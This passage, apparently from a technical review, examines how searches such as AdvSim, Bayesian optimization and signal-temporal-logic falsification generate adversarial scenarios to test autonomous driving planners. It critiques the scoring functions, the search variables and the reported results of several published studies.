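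Post-encroachment time measures near misses between crossing vehicles directly. It is the time between one vehicle leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it:

$$
\mathrm{PET} = t_{\text{entry}}(\text{later vehicle}) - t_{\text{exit}}(\text{earlier vehicle})
$$

Post-encroachment time is the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another arriving there. If a turning car clears the patch at 3.0 seconds and the ego vehicle arrives at 3.8, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Calculating it requires no prediction, but it is defined only if both vehicles pass through the patch. If the ego vehicle stops and waits without entering the patch, the run has no value, and the tester must decide what to enter for it.

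A fourth family of metrics measures how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. If the other car is braking at b, the required deceleration is b + (v_ego − v_other)²/(2d), where d is the gap. At the end of the lane change this is 4 + 3²/(2 × 4.5) = 5 m/s². A car on a dry road can brake that hard, but it must start at once because a one-second delay would use up the whole gap. The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the hardest braking available. At 1 or more, braking alone cannot prevent the crash.

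Most of these measures give a value for each moment, but the search needs one number per run. The simplest choice is the value at the worst moment. Westhofen and colleagues also describe summing over time the amount by which the time to collision falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 2 seconds, a dip to 1.5 seconds contributes 0.1 if it lasts 0.2 seconds and 1.0 if it lasts 2 seconds, although the worst value is the same in both cases.

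### AdvSim's three costs

Wang and colleagues also sum over time. AdvSim's failure score has three parts:

$$
L = \ell_{\text{IL}}(\tau_h,\tau_0) + \sum_t \ell^{\,t}_{\text{col}} + \sum_t c^{\,t}_{o}
$$

The stack plans the trajectory τ₀, and τ_h is the trajectory a human driver took in the recorded traffic that the scenario comes from. The imitation cost ℓ_IL measures the distance between them. The collision cost ℓ_col steers the search towards plans that hit another actor, not necessarily the perturbed one. The remaining cost, c_o, covers lane violations, hard acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

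The team ran the search against P3, a neural planner trained end to end on lidar data, using different combinations of these costs. They also tried two scores from other work. One was the closest distance to the ego vehicle, which Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues used in 2019. The other was the max-margin loss used to train P3, which grows when the planner rates another path above the human's.

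| Score that the search maximized | Collisions within 5 s | Distance from human path at 5 s | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scenarios) | 8.5% | 4.74 m | 3.09 | 1.79 |
| Imitation cost | 14.8% | 7.06 m | 3.22 | 2.31 |
| Collision cost | 30.6% | 5.31 m | 3.01 | 1.86 |
| Rule and comfort cost | 9.0% | 5.30 m | 3.52 | 2.08 |
| Imitation and collision | 32.0% | 6.63 m | 3.18 | 2.18 |
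| Collision, rule and comfort | 30.6% | 5.61 m | 3.44 | 2.07 |
| All three | 29.5% | 6.12 m | 3.33 | 2.17 |
| Closest distance | 13.5% | 5.57 m | 3.16 | 2.00 |
| Max-margin loss | 18.3% | 5.76 m | 3.02 | 1.96 |

The collision cost accounts for nearly all the collisions found. Adding the imitation cost raises the collision rate by 1.4 points, or about 6 of the 409 validation scenarios. That is too few to show a benefit, especially since the paper's comparison of search algorithms lists 28.5% for what appears to be the same setting, with the other three columns unchanged. The imitation cost does make plans stray further from the human path, but that is not a failure in itself, since a stack that overtakes where the human followed may be driving well.

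The gap between the collision cost and the closest distance is 17 points, or about 70 scenarios, which is too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues don't explain it. A likely reason is that, as described above, a car can come very close to the ego vehicle without threatening it, so the search would waste queries on harmless close passes.

The team used only the imitation and collision costs in their other experiments because collisions mattered most to them. They suggest that testers interested in one kind of failure use only the matching costs, and the table supports this. Searching with all three costs at once gave fewer collisions than the collision cost alone and a smaller deviation than the imitation cost alone.

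### Turning written requirements into scores

Adding costs together does not define which total counts as a failure. With signal temporal logic, the tester instead starts from the requirement and writes it as a formula. The formula combines conditions of the form μ(x) ≥ 0 on signals such as the gap or the speed, using "and", "or" and "not" and operators over time such as "always" and "eventually". For the cut-in, a tester might require that the gap always exceeds 2 metres and that braking always stays below 6 m/s².

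A formula of this kind is true or false for each run, but it also has a robustness value, which measures the margin by which the run satisfies it. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" the larger, and "not" flips the sign. If the smallest gap in a run is 2.6 metres and the hardest braking is 5.5 m/s², the margins are 0.6 and 0.5, so the robustness is 0.5. A run whose gap shrinks to 1.6 metres violates the formula, and its robustness is negative, at most −0.4. The failure score is the robustness with its sign reversed. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes the search that robustness makes possible as hill climbing, which tries inputs in the direction of falling robustness in the hope of reaching a negative value.

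Taking the smaller of two margins can hide one of them when their units differ. Suppose the ego vehicle must stay under 110 km/h and within half a metre of the lane centre. At 80 km/h the speed margin is 30, while the lane margin can never exceed 0.5. The robustness therefore equals the lane margin and gives the search no information about speed until the car is within 0.5 km/h of the limit. Once the car is speeding by 5 km/h, the robustness equals the speed margin and hides every lane violation.

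Testers can rescale each signal to a common range, but Corso and colleagues point out that testers may not know the signals' ranges beforehand. The survey also describes a method that computes a robustness for each signal separately and uses a bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing trials among options with unknown rewards, to choose which signal to pursue next.

### One model for each condition

Minimum and maximum operations also put kinks in the score, so Ghosh and colleagues model each condition separately and apply these operations to the predictions. For each candidate, they calculate a pessimistic margin from each model, equal to the predicted mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. They then combine the margins according to the formula and run the candidate with the lowest result.

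Suppose the models predict a gap margin of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a braking margin of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Subtracting two standard deviations from each leaves 0.5 and −0.4. If the requirement joins the conditions with "and", the candidate's value is −0.4, because violating either condition fails the requirement. If it joins them with "or", the value is 0.5, because the candidate fails only if it violates both.

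Ghosh and colleagues compared modeling each term separately with modeling only the maximum on an artificial problem, minimizing max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65) for w between 0 and 10. The function is negative, which counts as a failure, on only about 1.6% of that range, and its lowest point is at the kink where the two curves cross. They ran 15 searches of 50 iterations, each from 5 random starting points. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, every search settled on the minimum in about 5 iterations. With one model for the maximum, a search took more than 35 iterations, and 5 of the 15 never found the minimum. In one case the paper plots, the single model's 95% confidence band excluded the true minimum, so the search settled on a point that was not a failure.

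The team then tested learned controllers on two standard control tasks, with 200 queries per search and ten repetitions. In one task, Reacher, a simulated two-dimensional robot arm must reach a target. The search varied six quantities, and a run counted as safe if the arm reached the target or did not rotate unnecessarily. Searches with separate models consistently found more failures than searches with a single model, and random sampling found none in three of the ten repetitions. The worst failures were similarly severe, averaging −0.1283 with separate models and −0.1212 with a single model.

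In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must drive up the hill on its right. The search varied five quantities, including the starting position and the engine power. The car had to either reach the goal quickly or stay near its starting point and within a speed bound. For a controller trained with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the worst failure averaged −0.54 with a separate model for each of these three conditions, −0.39 with a single model and −0.04 with random sampling. But the single model found fewer failures than random sampling. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the model being so inaccurate that its suggestions were worse than random ones. A second controller, trained with a different algorithm, gave similar but less drastic results.

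Their only driving example is much simpler than a driving stack. A car approaches an obstacle at 3 m/s, a one-line formula sets its acceleration, and the search chooses the errors in 100 successive distance readings. Over 250 queries, Bayesian optimization on all 100 variables found more collisions than random sampling, and its worst overshoot averaged 0.0138, compared with 0.0067 for random sampling. Compressing the variables into fewer dimensions made Bayesian optimization less effective. It did surprisingly well with all 100 variables, but the task is probably easier than one would expect for that many variables because the readings feed a simple linear controller. The example also has only one condition, so it doesn't test whether separate models help.

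Other evidence for separate models comes from minBO, a similar algorithm by a different group. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) summarizes the results as showing that minBO always did at least as well as Bayesian optimization on the minimum alone, and significantly better when the requirements had different scales.

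### Jumps and flat regions

Separate models do not remove the jumps that arise when the planner switches manoeuvre. Suppose a stack brakes behind the other car when the gap is 20 metres or less, and changes lane when it is wider. The closest distance might be 2 metres for a gap of 20 and 6 metres for a gap of 21. Under a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 5 metres and a signal standard deviation of 2 metres, the two scores would typically differ by about 0.4 metres, although the actual difference is 4 metres.

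Refitting the kernel resolves the conflict by either shortening the length scale or increasing the noise variance. A shorter length scale requires more tests, even where the score is smooth. A larger noise variance blurs the boundary between manoeuvres, which makes it harder to find the late or wrong choices of manoeuvre that testers are looking for. Wang and colleagues note that their score is not smooth in the perturbation and cite this as a reason why methods that estimate gradients did worse than Bayesian optimization, but they did not test how much it harmed the Gaussian process.

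*Part-X* (2021) divides the search space into regions and fits a separate Gaussian process to each, so a jump in one region need not distort the fit in another. The algorithm splits a region further only when it cannot yet classify that region, for instance as passing or failing. But each regional model needs its own tests, and 75 queries are hardly enough.

The collision cost can also be nearly flat. If the other car is far away and pulling ahead, the time to collision is infinite and small changes barely affect the cost. Testers can partly avoid this by choosing better starting scenes. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) samples 20 possible futures for each recorded scene from a learned traffic model. It keeps the scene only if, in at least one future, another road user comes within 10 metres of the ego vehicle, not from behind and not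 across undrivable ground. AdvSim also starts from stretches of recorded traffic in which other vehicles cross the ego vehicle's possible paths.

A second score can also give the search a slope to follow where the first is flat, or at least a reason to look elsewhere. In a six-variable version of their highway test, Awasthi and colleagues found that sideways displacement alone was again a poor guide to cases where the planner found no plan. One search needed 472 simulations to find such a case. Alternating between displacement and the planner's status code lowered the mean, median and spread of the number of simulations needed.

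### Collisions that teach nothing

A graded score can also favor crashes that no change to the stack would prevent. The highest-scoring cut-in, for example, may be one in which the other car swerves into the ego vehicle's door. Wang and colleagues rule out many such cases in advance. Their feasible set excludes any motion that would hit the ego vehicle on the path the human driver took, so at least one collision-free path always remains. But the stack plans from one second of lidar data, so it may not have enough information to choose that path in time.

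Other teams sort collisions into avoidable and unavoidable afterwards, using quite different tests. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) tries a fixed set of candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle and discards the scenario if all of them collide. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable if both camera and lidar detected the other road user in at least 90% of the frames in the last three seconds. Three seconds is a reasonable time to react at the test speed of 3 m/s, but much less so at motorway speeds.

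*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a rule of thumb that counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled instant in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The stopping distance is v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres, or 49.6 metres at 25 m/s. A crash after the 12-metre cut-in would therefore count as unavoidable unless the next lane was free, although braking at 5 m/s² as soon as the other car braked would have prevented it. The rule can also count an unavoidable crash as avoidable, because it includes free space to the side that opens up too late to use. The paper calls the measure weak evidence.

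The share of generated collisions that are useless depends on the generator and on the test. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) estimates that an ideal driving system could have avoided more than 90% of the paper's generated accidents by acting about two seconds before impact. A real stack could probably avoid fewer, because it has blind spots and reaction delay.

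Zhong and colleagues note that several studies in their survey look specifically for collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. They argue that this standard is too narrow, because vehicles meant to be safer than human drivers should also avoid accidents that others cause, where possible. In the 12-metre cut-in, for example, most people would blame the other driver, but a stack that fails to brake has a defect worth fixing.

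A tester can also build such judgements into the score. Corso and colleagues describe penalties for disturbances that break traffic rules, and a term that favours likely disturbances. A smooth penalty does little harm to the surrogate model, but resetting the score of every unavoidable crash to zero creates a new jump next to the most severe crashes that the stack could have avoided. Filtering after the search leaves the score intact but uses some of the query budget on crashes that the tester will discard.

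## Searching over a few scenario parameters

In the motorway cut-in, five numbers determine everything the other car does. In many published searches, the tester likewise writes a script for the actors and leaves a few numbers in it for the search to set.

Zhong and colleagues group scenario parameters by when they take effect. Some act only at the start of the run, such as an actor's position or speed. Others describe a behaviour that begins partway through, such as the distance at which a waiting pedestrian steps into the road and her walking speed. A third group sets a control policy, a rule that moves the actor at every time step based on the traffic situation. A car given only a starting speed drives straight ahead, but two or three policy parameters can make it follow, close in and swerve. Zhong and colleagues found no consensus on how to describe an actor's motion, and note that finer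 control over it needs more search variables.

Of the 32 studies in their survey, eleven used evolutionary algorithms and only three used Bayesian optimization. Of those three, a 2018 study looked for the boundary between safe and unsafe cases for an adaptive cruise control system, and two 2019 studies looked for failures.

### Actors that react

*Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators* (Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek, 2019) searched over policy parameters for simulated vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA. According to Zhong and colleagues, the policy took the current state of the scene and returned each actor's next location and speed. The network under test used a front camera and had learned by imitation to keep its lane, follow other vehicles and brake in emergencies. The score was the distance between the ego vehicle and the other actor, and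 the aim was to find a first failure in as few simulations as possible.

Policy parameters keep the search dimension low even when the motion is complicated, but they can make the score harder to predict. A pedestrian who decides at every step whether to keep walking may cross in front of the car at one parameter value and behind it at a slightly different one, so the score jumps between the two.

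The team also used the scenarios it found to train the network further. Schütt, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of Scenario Exploration to Find New Scenarios for the Development*, object that this makes the scenarios unsuitable as a test set, because each one targeted the version of the driving function that existed when it was found. The objection is partly right, since a crash found early is weak evidence about the final network until the scenario is rerun on it. Rerunning all the scenarios on the final network would take little compute and give a valid result for each, but it would miss weaknesses that appeared during the later training, because no search had looked for them.

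*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) searches over a single variable with a reactive pedestrian. It simulates pedestrians with COMMOTIONS, a model of human crossing behaviour, and gives each one a different set of behavioural parameters. For each pedestrian, a separate Bayesian optimization varies the car's time to arrival between 6 and 18 seconds to find the value that gives the smallest post-encroachment time. Cases with a post-encroachment time below 1.5 seconds become adversarial tests.

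The search leaves the pedestrian's habits to the model here, so the near misses come from plausible behaviour. The case for Bayesian optimization is weaker, because the paper argues that grids need too many runs in high-dimensional spaces, but this search has one dimension. A grid with half-second steps needs only 25 runs per pedestrian, so a surrogate model helps much only if it needs far fewer.

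### Variables from a hazard analysis

The choice of variables and their ranges often rests on intuition. In *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues derived theirs from Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in how a system's parts control one another.

The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the states that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of nested feedback loops. Next, the analyst checks whether each control action in the loops could be unsafe because the system fails to issue it, issues it when it should not, gets the timing or order wrong, or stops it too soon or holds it too long. The analyst then looks for the belief behind the unsafe action, such as "the road is clear". The pass criterion comes from the negation of that belief, and the search variables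 come from the circumstances that make the action unsafe.

The team applied this to a low-speed automated vehicle in CarMaker, a commercial vehicle simulator. The vehicle was a Level 4 system, which drives without a human fallback inside a limited area. A pedestrian comes out from behind parked cars. The unsafe action is braking too weakly after the vehicle has detected her, and the run passes if the two do not collide. The search had four variables:

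| Search variable | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 40 to 60 km/h |
| Pedestrian speed | 5 to 20 km/h |
| Pedestrian's crossing angle | 0 to 10° |
| Vehicle's braking rate after the stop command | 3 to 6 m/s² |

Specifying the first three variables to two decimal places and the braking rate in whole steps gives 9 billion possible tests. The score is the distance between the car and the pedestrian minus 5 metres, so it is 0 at the edge of a safety zone and −5 at contact. The search minimizes this score using expected improvement.

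For rules with several conditions, the team treats each condition separately, as Ghosh and colleagues do, but runs a full search for each one. The pedestrian test has only one condition, so it does not use this part of the method.

The search found a collision when the vehicle travelled at 58 km/h and braked at 3 m/s², and the pedestrian moved at 17.8 km/h with a crossing angle of 4.6°. Gangopadhyay and colleagues list four more failing combinations, all with braking at 3 or 4 m/s². They saw no violation with braking above 5 m/s² and conclude that braking harder than this is safe in this scenario.

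The paper's numbers make that conclusion doubtful. The radar range was 15 metres, and braking at 5 m/s² stops a car within 15 metres only from speeds up to 44 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² for 15 metres is still moving at 36 km/h. So in most of the permitted speed range, the vehicle avoids the pedestrian only if she has not yet reached its path or has already left it. The search may have missed the timings that lead to a collision at higher braking rates.

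Two of the four variables also describe the vehicle under test rather than its surroundings. Early in a design, engineers can learn what the vehicle requires by letting the search choose a high speed and weak brakes. This does not reveal a fault in a finished stack, which chooses its own speed and braking.

The paper gives the surrogate model's kernel as exp(−|w − w′|²), with one fixed length scale for speeds, angles and braking rates, and mentions no rescaling. If the software applied this formula directly to speeds in km/h, two tests that differ by 2 km/h would have a correlation of only 0.02. The result of one test would then barely affect the model's predictions for the next, and the search would behave much like random sampling. The team did not run a random baseline, which could have shown whether this happened.

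### Cutting out a failure and searching again

Gangopadhyay and colleagues remove each failure region once the search has found it, so that the search doesn't return to the same failure. Suppose the stack in the cut-in example crashes for gaps between 11 and 14 metres, and the search has found a crash at 12 metres. The algorithm then proceeds as follows.

1. Search on either side of 12 metres for the gaps at which the score crosses zero, here 11 and 14.
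2. Remove everything between them from the permitted range.
3. Start a new search in each remaining piece, here 5 to 11 metres and 14 to 50 metres.
4. Repeat until no pieces remain.

Step 1 finds an edge of the failure region by minimizing the squared score with the same Bayesian optimization. The score is negative inside the region and positive outside, so its square is zero at the edges and positive elsewhere. The tester sets a step size for how far from the score's minimum to look, and the algorithm increases it if it finds no edge.

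With several variables, the algorithm finds two edges along each variable and removes the box between them. In tests on functions with known minima, it found all 512 minima of the product of ten variables, each between −50 and 50. On the Hölder table function, a standard test function with four global minima and many shallower ones, it found 56 regions. The paper doesn't report how many evaluations these searches took, so it is unclear how much testing the method requires.

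The number of simulations needed grows quickly with the number of variables. For the five-variable cut-in, each failure needs one search for the minimum and at least ten for the edges. If each search took 10 runs and no run served two searches, one failure would take at least 110 simulations, more than a whole budget of 75, before the algorithm began on the remaining pieces.

Boxes also fit some failure regions badly. A car hits a crossing pedestrian only if both reach the same spot at the same time, so collisions at higher car speeds involve faster pedestrians, and the failures form a diagonal band in the plane of the two speeds. An axis-aligned box that covers the whole band also covers safe cases, while a smaller box removes only part of the band and leaves the rest for the next search to find again.

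The five failures that Gangopadhyay and colleagues list are consistent with this. In all five, the vehicle's speed is between 3.0 and 3.6 times the pedestrian's, although the vehicle's speed ranges from 42 to 60 km/h. The failures may well lie on one band, which an engineer would treat as a single fault. According to Zhong and colleagues, the study counts failures by region of the search space, so it would count the band more than once if the band spanned several regions.

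The algorithm's convergence proof offers less assurance than it seems to, because it relies on a result for Gaussian processes of finite smoothness. The paper instead uses the squared exponential kernel, which is infinitely smooth. The proof also doesn't establish how many simulations convergence takes.

### A pedestrian at a junction

Schütt and colleagues tested a driving function at a junction in CarMaker, once turning right and once turning left. A pedestrian crosses the ego vehicle's path, and the scene also includes a truck and a second car. The search used Thompson sampling and varied three parameters: how long the pedestrian waits before crossing (0 to 7 seconds), where the ego vehicle starts along a 50-metre stretch of road, and the second car's maximum speed (12.5 to 30 m/s). The team repeated the search with five scores, two based on distance and three on time, each measuring only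 the danger to the pedestrian.

The team divided the ranges into 50, 250 and 50 steps, which makes 625,000 scenarios. At 30 seconds each, running them all would take 217 days on one machine. The search instead used about 430 simulations in each of two experiments, or 3.6 hours per experiment.

The most useful finding is that the truck hides the pedestrian from the ego vehicle when the vehicle turns right and reaches the junction just behind the truck. The dangerous cases lie on a diagonal band, where the later the pedestrian starts, the later the vehicle arrives. The areas identified were similar for all five scores, though some scores were more sensitive than others.

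The study also shows that varying one quantity at a time can be misleading. In a first experiment, the team fixed the starting position and the other car's speed and varied only the pedestrian's delay. In the left turn, the delay did not affect any score. When the team varied all three, they found a dangerous cluster at a delay of about 2 seconds, where the truck interfered.

The second car's speed, by contrast, had almost no effect in either turn. In the right turn its path never crosses the ego vehicle's. In the left turn it starts so close to the junction that it may not reach its maximum speed, in which case changing that maximum has no effect. In a third experiment the team replaced the pedestrian's delay with the second car's starting position, and in the left turn the car then mattered in some parts of the range.

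The reduction in scenarios looks larger than it is because the full grid includes the car's speed, which has no effect. Without speed, the grid shrinks from 625,000 to 12,500 scenarios. Its steps of 0.14 seconds and 0.2 metres are also much finer than needed to find a dangerous band. If the figure of 430 refers to a single search, a plain grid of 20 delays by 21 starting positions would have needed about as many scenarios. To use that grid, the tester would have to know beforehand that speed doesn't matter. Latin hypercube sampling doesn't require this, because a variable with no effect doesn't increase the number of samples needed. The team didn't compare the search with either method.

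### Savings measured against a grid

Awasthi and colleagues ran their full grids, so their study, unlike the others, allows a direct comparison with Bayesian optimization. They report that Bayesian optimization found both kinds of failure in their highway planner with one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the full grid. The six-variable version added the ego vehicle's sideways starting position, wind gusts up to 25 m/s, and road friction from icy to dry.

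The comparison sets two different tasks against each other, because the grid maps every failure while the search stops after finding one of each kind. Random sampling that stops at the same point is a fairer rival, and the grid results are enough to estimate how it would do. If the two kinds of failure make up shares p₁ and p₂ of all tests, the expected number of random tests until both have appeared is

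$$
\frac{1}{p_1}+\frac{1}{p_2}-\frac{1}{p_1+p_2}
$$

| | Three variables | Six variables |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in the grid | 1,331 | 19,800 |
| Share in which the planner finds no plan | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Share in which the vehicle leaves the road | 4.2% | 31.2% |
| Random tests expected until both appear | 37 | 28 |
| Initial runs before the model chooses any test | 15 | 30 |

In the six-variable case, random sampling would on average find both failures before the search had finished its initial runs, using about 700 times fewer simulations than the full grid. This estimate slightly favors random sampling, because grids place many points on the edges of the ranges, where the failures lie. Even so, the reported savings mostly reflect the size of the full grid. For three variables, Awasthi and colleagues report averages below 100 simulations, which does not show that the search needed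 fewer than 37.

The six-variable result is also weak evidence that the method scales. Adding wind and ice made the vehicle leave the road in almost a third of the tests instead of one in 25, so the larger space was in that respect easier to search. A harder test would add variables while keeping failures rare.

The stopping rule also depends on the grid. The search ended once it had found a case in each failure cluster, and the team knew about the clusters only because it had already simulated the whole grid. Someone testing a new stack would not know whether to stop after the first kind of failure or keep looking for a second.

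Surrogate models can still help when there are only a few variables. Zhu and colleagues' GLIS searches, described earlier, found far more collisions than Latin hypercube sampling, a fair baseline.

### Simple drivers and fixed scripts

The driving functions in these studies are mostly much simpler than a commercial stack. Schütt and colleagues' function processed simulated camera, lidar and radar data, but it made driving decisions with a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets acceleration from speed, gap and closing speed. Awasthi and colleagues tested a planner that treats keeping clear of the other car as a hard constraint, and it never collides but fails in other ways. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* used CARLA's built-in controller for its search, although the fuller open-source stack Autoware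 was available, because the built-in controller could run hundreds of simulations automatically.

Zhong and colleagues saw the same pattern across the field in 2021. Many methods had been shown to work on only one or two systems below commercial grade, and how well they would transfer remained an open question. Testing a simple driver instead of a full stack could affect a search in two ways. A simple formula responds smoothly to a slightly smaller gap, which suits a Gaussian process, whereas a stack with learned perception and several possible manoeuvres changes its behaviour abruptly more often. A simple driver probably also fails more often, which makes failures easier to find for every search method, and most of all for random sampling.

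Scripted scenarios can also include unlikely behavior. In Gangopadhyay and colleagues' scenario, a pedestrian runs into the road at up to 20 km/h, and in all five failures they list, the pedestrian is moving at least 11 km/h. Most people walk at about 5 km/h. The crashes are possible, but a tester would want to know how often pedestrians run into the road this fast before spending a month of engineering on them.

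Searching over a fixed script also can't find failures that the script's variables cannot express. In the cut-in example, the other car changes lane once and then brakes. No setting of the five variables makes it start to move over, drift back and then cut in sharply, although drivers do this and a stack's prediction module might handle it badly. A tester who thinks of this maneuver can add variables for it. Alternatively, the search can set the car's acceleration and steering at every time step.

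## Searching over whole trajectories in AdvSim

In AdvSim, the search sets another car's acceleration and steering at every time step and can also change the car's starting position and speed. Wang and colleagues ran the search against complete lidar-based stacks in scenes from recorded traffic.

AdvSim runs each search on one recorded scene. Before the search starts, it picks the actor to perturb and builds that actor's set of feasible trajectories. Every query then goes through the same six steps.

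1. The acquisition function picks a perturbation, which is a list of changes to the actor's starting state, accelerations and steering.
2. The kinematic bicycle model turns the perturbation into a trajectory.
3. AdvSim replaces this trajectory with the nearest one in the feasible set.
4. A lidar simulator edits the recorded sensor data to show the actor on its new path.
5. The stack reads one second of this data and plans the next five seconds.
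6. The scoring function rates the plan, and the search adds the result to its data.

After 75 queries the search returns the trajectory with the highest score.

### Choosing the scene and the actor

The scenes come from UrbanScenarios, which contains 5,000 driving logs, each 25 seconds long, from several North American cities. For much of a typical log, no other vehicle can affect the ego vehicle, so a small change to another car's motion makes no difference. To find busy moments, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 possible paths for each manoeuvre open to the ego vehicle, such as keeping its lane or changing lane, at two-second intervals in each log. They calculated how many of these paths hit another actor's recorded path, ignoring collisions with stationary vehicles and with the vehicle directly ahead. From each log they kept the six seconds with the highest collision rate, which gave 3,953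 training scenes and 409 validation scenes. These are difficult moments in city traffic, so failure rates on them don't represent average driving.

AdvSim first considers the actor closest to the ego vehicle. It samples 200,000 random trajectories for that actor and removes the implausible ones. If at least 100 (0.05%) remain, the search perturbs this actor's trajectory. Otherwise, AdvSim moves on to the next closest actor.

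### The kinematic bicycle model

The kinematic bicycle model limits the search to paths that a car could drive. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that the wheels roll without sliding sideways. In a simple version with time steps of length Δt, the motion follows

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{t+1} &= x_t + v_t\cos\theta_t\,\Delta t, & \qquad y_{t+1} &= y_t + v_t\sin\theta_t\,\Delta t,\\
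\theta_{t+1} &= \theta_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t, & \qquad v_{t+1} &= v_t + a_t\,\Delta t,\\
\kappa_{t+1} &= \kappa_t + \dot{\kappa}_t\,\Delta t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here (x, y) is the car's position, θ its heading, v its speed and a its acceleration. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the circle the car is driving on, and is zero on a straight path. It depends on the angle of the front wheels, and its rate of change κ̇ is roughly how fast the driver turns the steering wheel. The car can move only in the direction it points, and its heading changes only while it moves along a curve.

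*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives two reasons for using the model in this field. It favours physically plausible motion, and it is differentiable, so a gradient-based method can work backwards through the whole sequence of steps. AdvSim treats the stack as a black box, so it needs only the plausible motion. KING, by Hanselmann and colleagues, relies on both.

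For T time steps, the perturbation is

$$
\delta = \left(\Delta x_0,\ \Delta y_0,\ \Delta\theta_0,\ \Delta v_0,\ a_0,\ \dot{\kappa}_0,\ \dots,\ a_{T-1},\ \dot{\kappa}_{T-1}\right)
$$

which makes 4 + 2T search variables. Wang and colleagues call this space low-dimensional but do not state T. Over the six seconds of a scene, one-second steps would give 16 variables and tenth-of-a-second steps would give 124. They set the following limits and rescale the perturbation so that every variable has the same range.

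| Quantity | Limits |
|---|---|
| Shift in starting position, in each direction | ±5 m |
| Change in starting speed | ±5 m/s |
| Change in starting heading | ±45° |
| Acceleration | −2 to 2 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | −3 to 3 m/s² |
| Curvature | −0.2 to 0.2 per metre |
| Change of curvature per unit of time | 0.05 per metre |

The search can shift a car's starting position sideways by up to 5 metres, more than the width of a lane, so it can place the car directly in front of the ego vehicle instead of making it cut in. Acceleration is limited to only 2 m/s², and drivers brake several times harder than that in an emergency, so the search can find a car that is unexpectedly slow but not one that stops abruptly. The motorway cut-in described earlier, with braking at 4 m/s², is also outside AdvSim's range.

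The variables also differ greatly in their effect. If the curvature of a car driving straight at 22 m/s rises at 0.001 m⁻¹ per second during the first half second and then stays constant, the car is about 2.7 metres to the side after five seconds, which is most of a lane. The same change in the last half second moves it by about one centimetre. A surrogate model with one length scale for all variables treats these two changes as equally important.

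### The feasible set

The bicycle model ensures that a car could drive the path, but not that the path makes sense among other traffic. AdvSim therefore removes every sampled trajectory that hits another actor, leaves the map's drivable area, or would hit the ego vehicle if the ego followed the human driver's path. These checks cover both the one second the stack observes and the five seconds it plans.

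The search can choose any perturbation within the limits, so many of the resulting trajectories fall outside the feasible set. AdvSim therefore projects each proposed trajectory onto the set by running the feasible trajectory closest to it in L2 distance (straight-line distance taken over the whole path). Every query then tests a plausible motion. However, the set is finite, and all perturbations projected to the same feasible trajectory get the same score.

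To illustrate the effect with a simplified cut-in and made-up numbers, suppose that only three trajectories remain. They are identical except that the car settles 10, 16 or 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, and their scores are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.

| Gap the search asked for | Gap AdvSim runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 10 m | 0.8 |
| 9 m | 10 m | 0.8 |
| 12 m | 10 m | 0.8 |
| 14 m | 16 m | 0.3 |
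| 22 m | 16 m | 0.3 |
| 25 m | 30 m | 0 |

Six queries give three different scores. The score is flat from 6 to 12 metres, drops by 0.5 between 12 and 14, and is flat again up to 22. A Gaussian process fitted to these results would have to fit steps caused by the projection, not the stack. It might also predict that all small gaps are equally dangerous, although the search never tested a gap below 10 metres.

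Queries repeat more often when the feasible set is smaller. If 100 trajectories remained and random perturbations were equally likely to land on each, 75 random queries would test only about 53 different trajectories. Running all 100 would take 25 more simulations than the search and would be certain to find the worst one if the stack always gives the same plan for the same input. Repeats matter much less in a set of many thousands. Wang and colleagues report only that the set has at least 100 trajectories, so it is unclear how often queries repeat. A tester could avoid repeats by computing the acquisition function directly for each feasible trajectory and skipping those already tested.

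### Editing the lidar sweep

Once the actor has a new path, the recorded lidar data no longer matches the scene because it shows the actor in its old position. Generating complete new sweeps for every query would be slow, so AdvSim edits the recorded ones using LiDARsim, a simulator that builds its 3D backgrounds and vehicle models from real recordings.

The edit works on range images, which store the distance each laser ray travelled before it hit something. AdvSim first deletes the points on the actor's old position, which leaves a hole where the actor stood and a shadow behind it that the rays never reached. LiDARsim calculates what those rays would have hit in the background, and AdvSim merges the real and simulated images by keeping the shorter distance for each ray.

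Next, AdvSim places a vehicle model at the new position and simulates the rays that hit it. It removes any recorded points that the vehicle now blocks from view. This step lets the search find perception failures. In one scene from Wang and colleagues, changing the motion of a nearby bus leads the ego vehicle to hit a crossing pedestrian, whose path the search did not change.

The simulator keeps the ego vehicle on its recorded path so that it can reuse the background. This loses little accuracy in an open-loop test because the stack's input covers only the second before it plans, and the ego vehicle has already driven that stretch by then.

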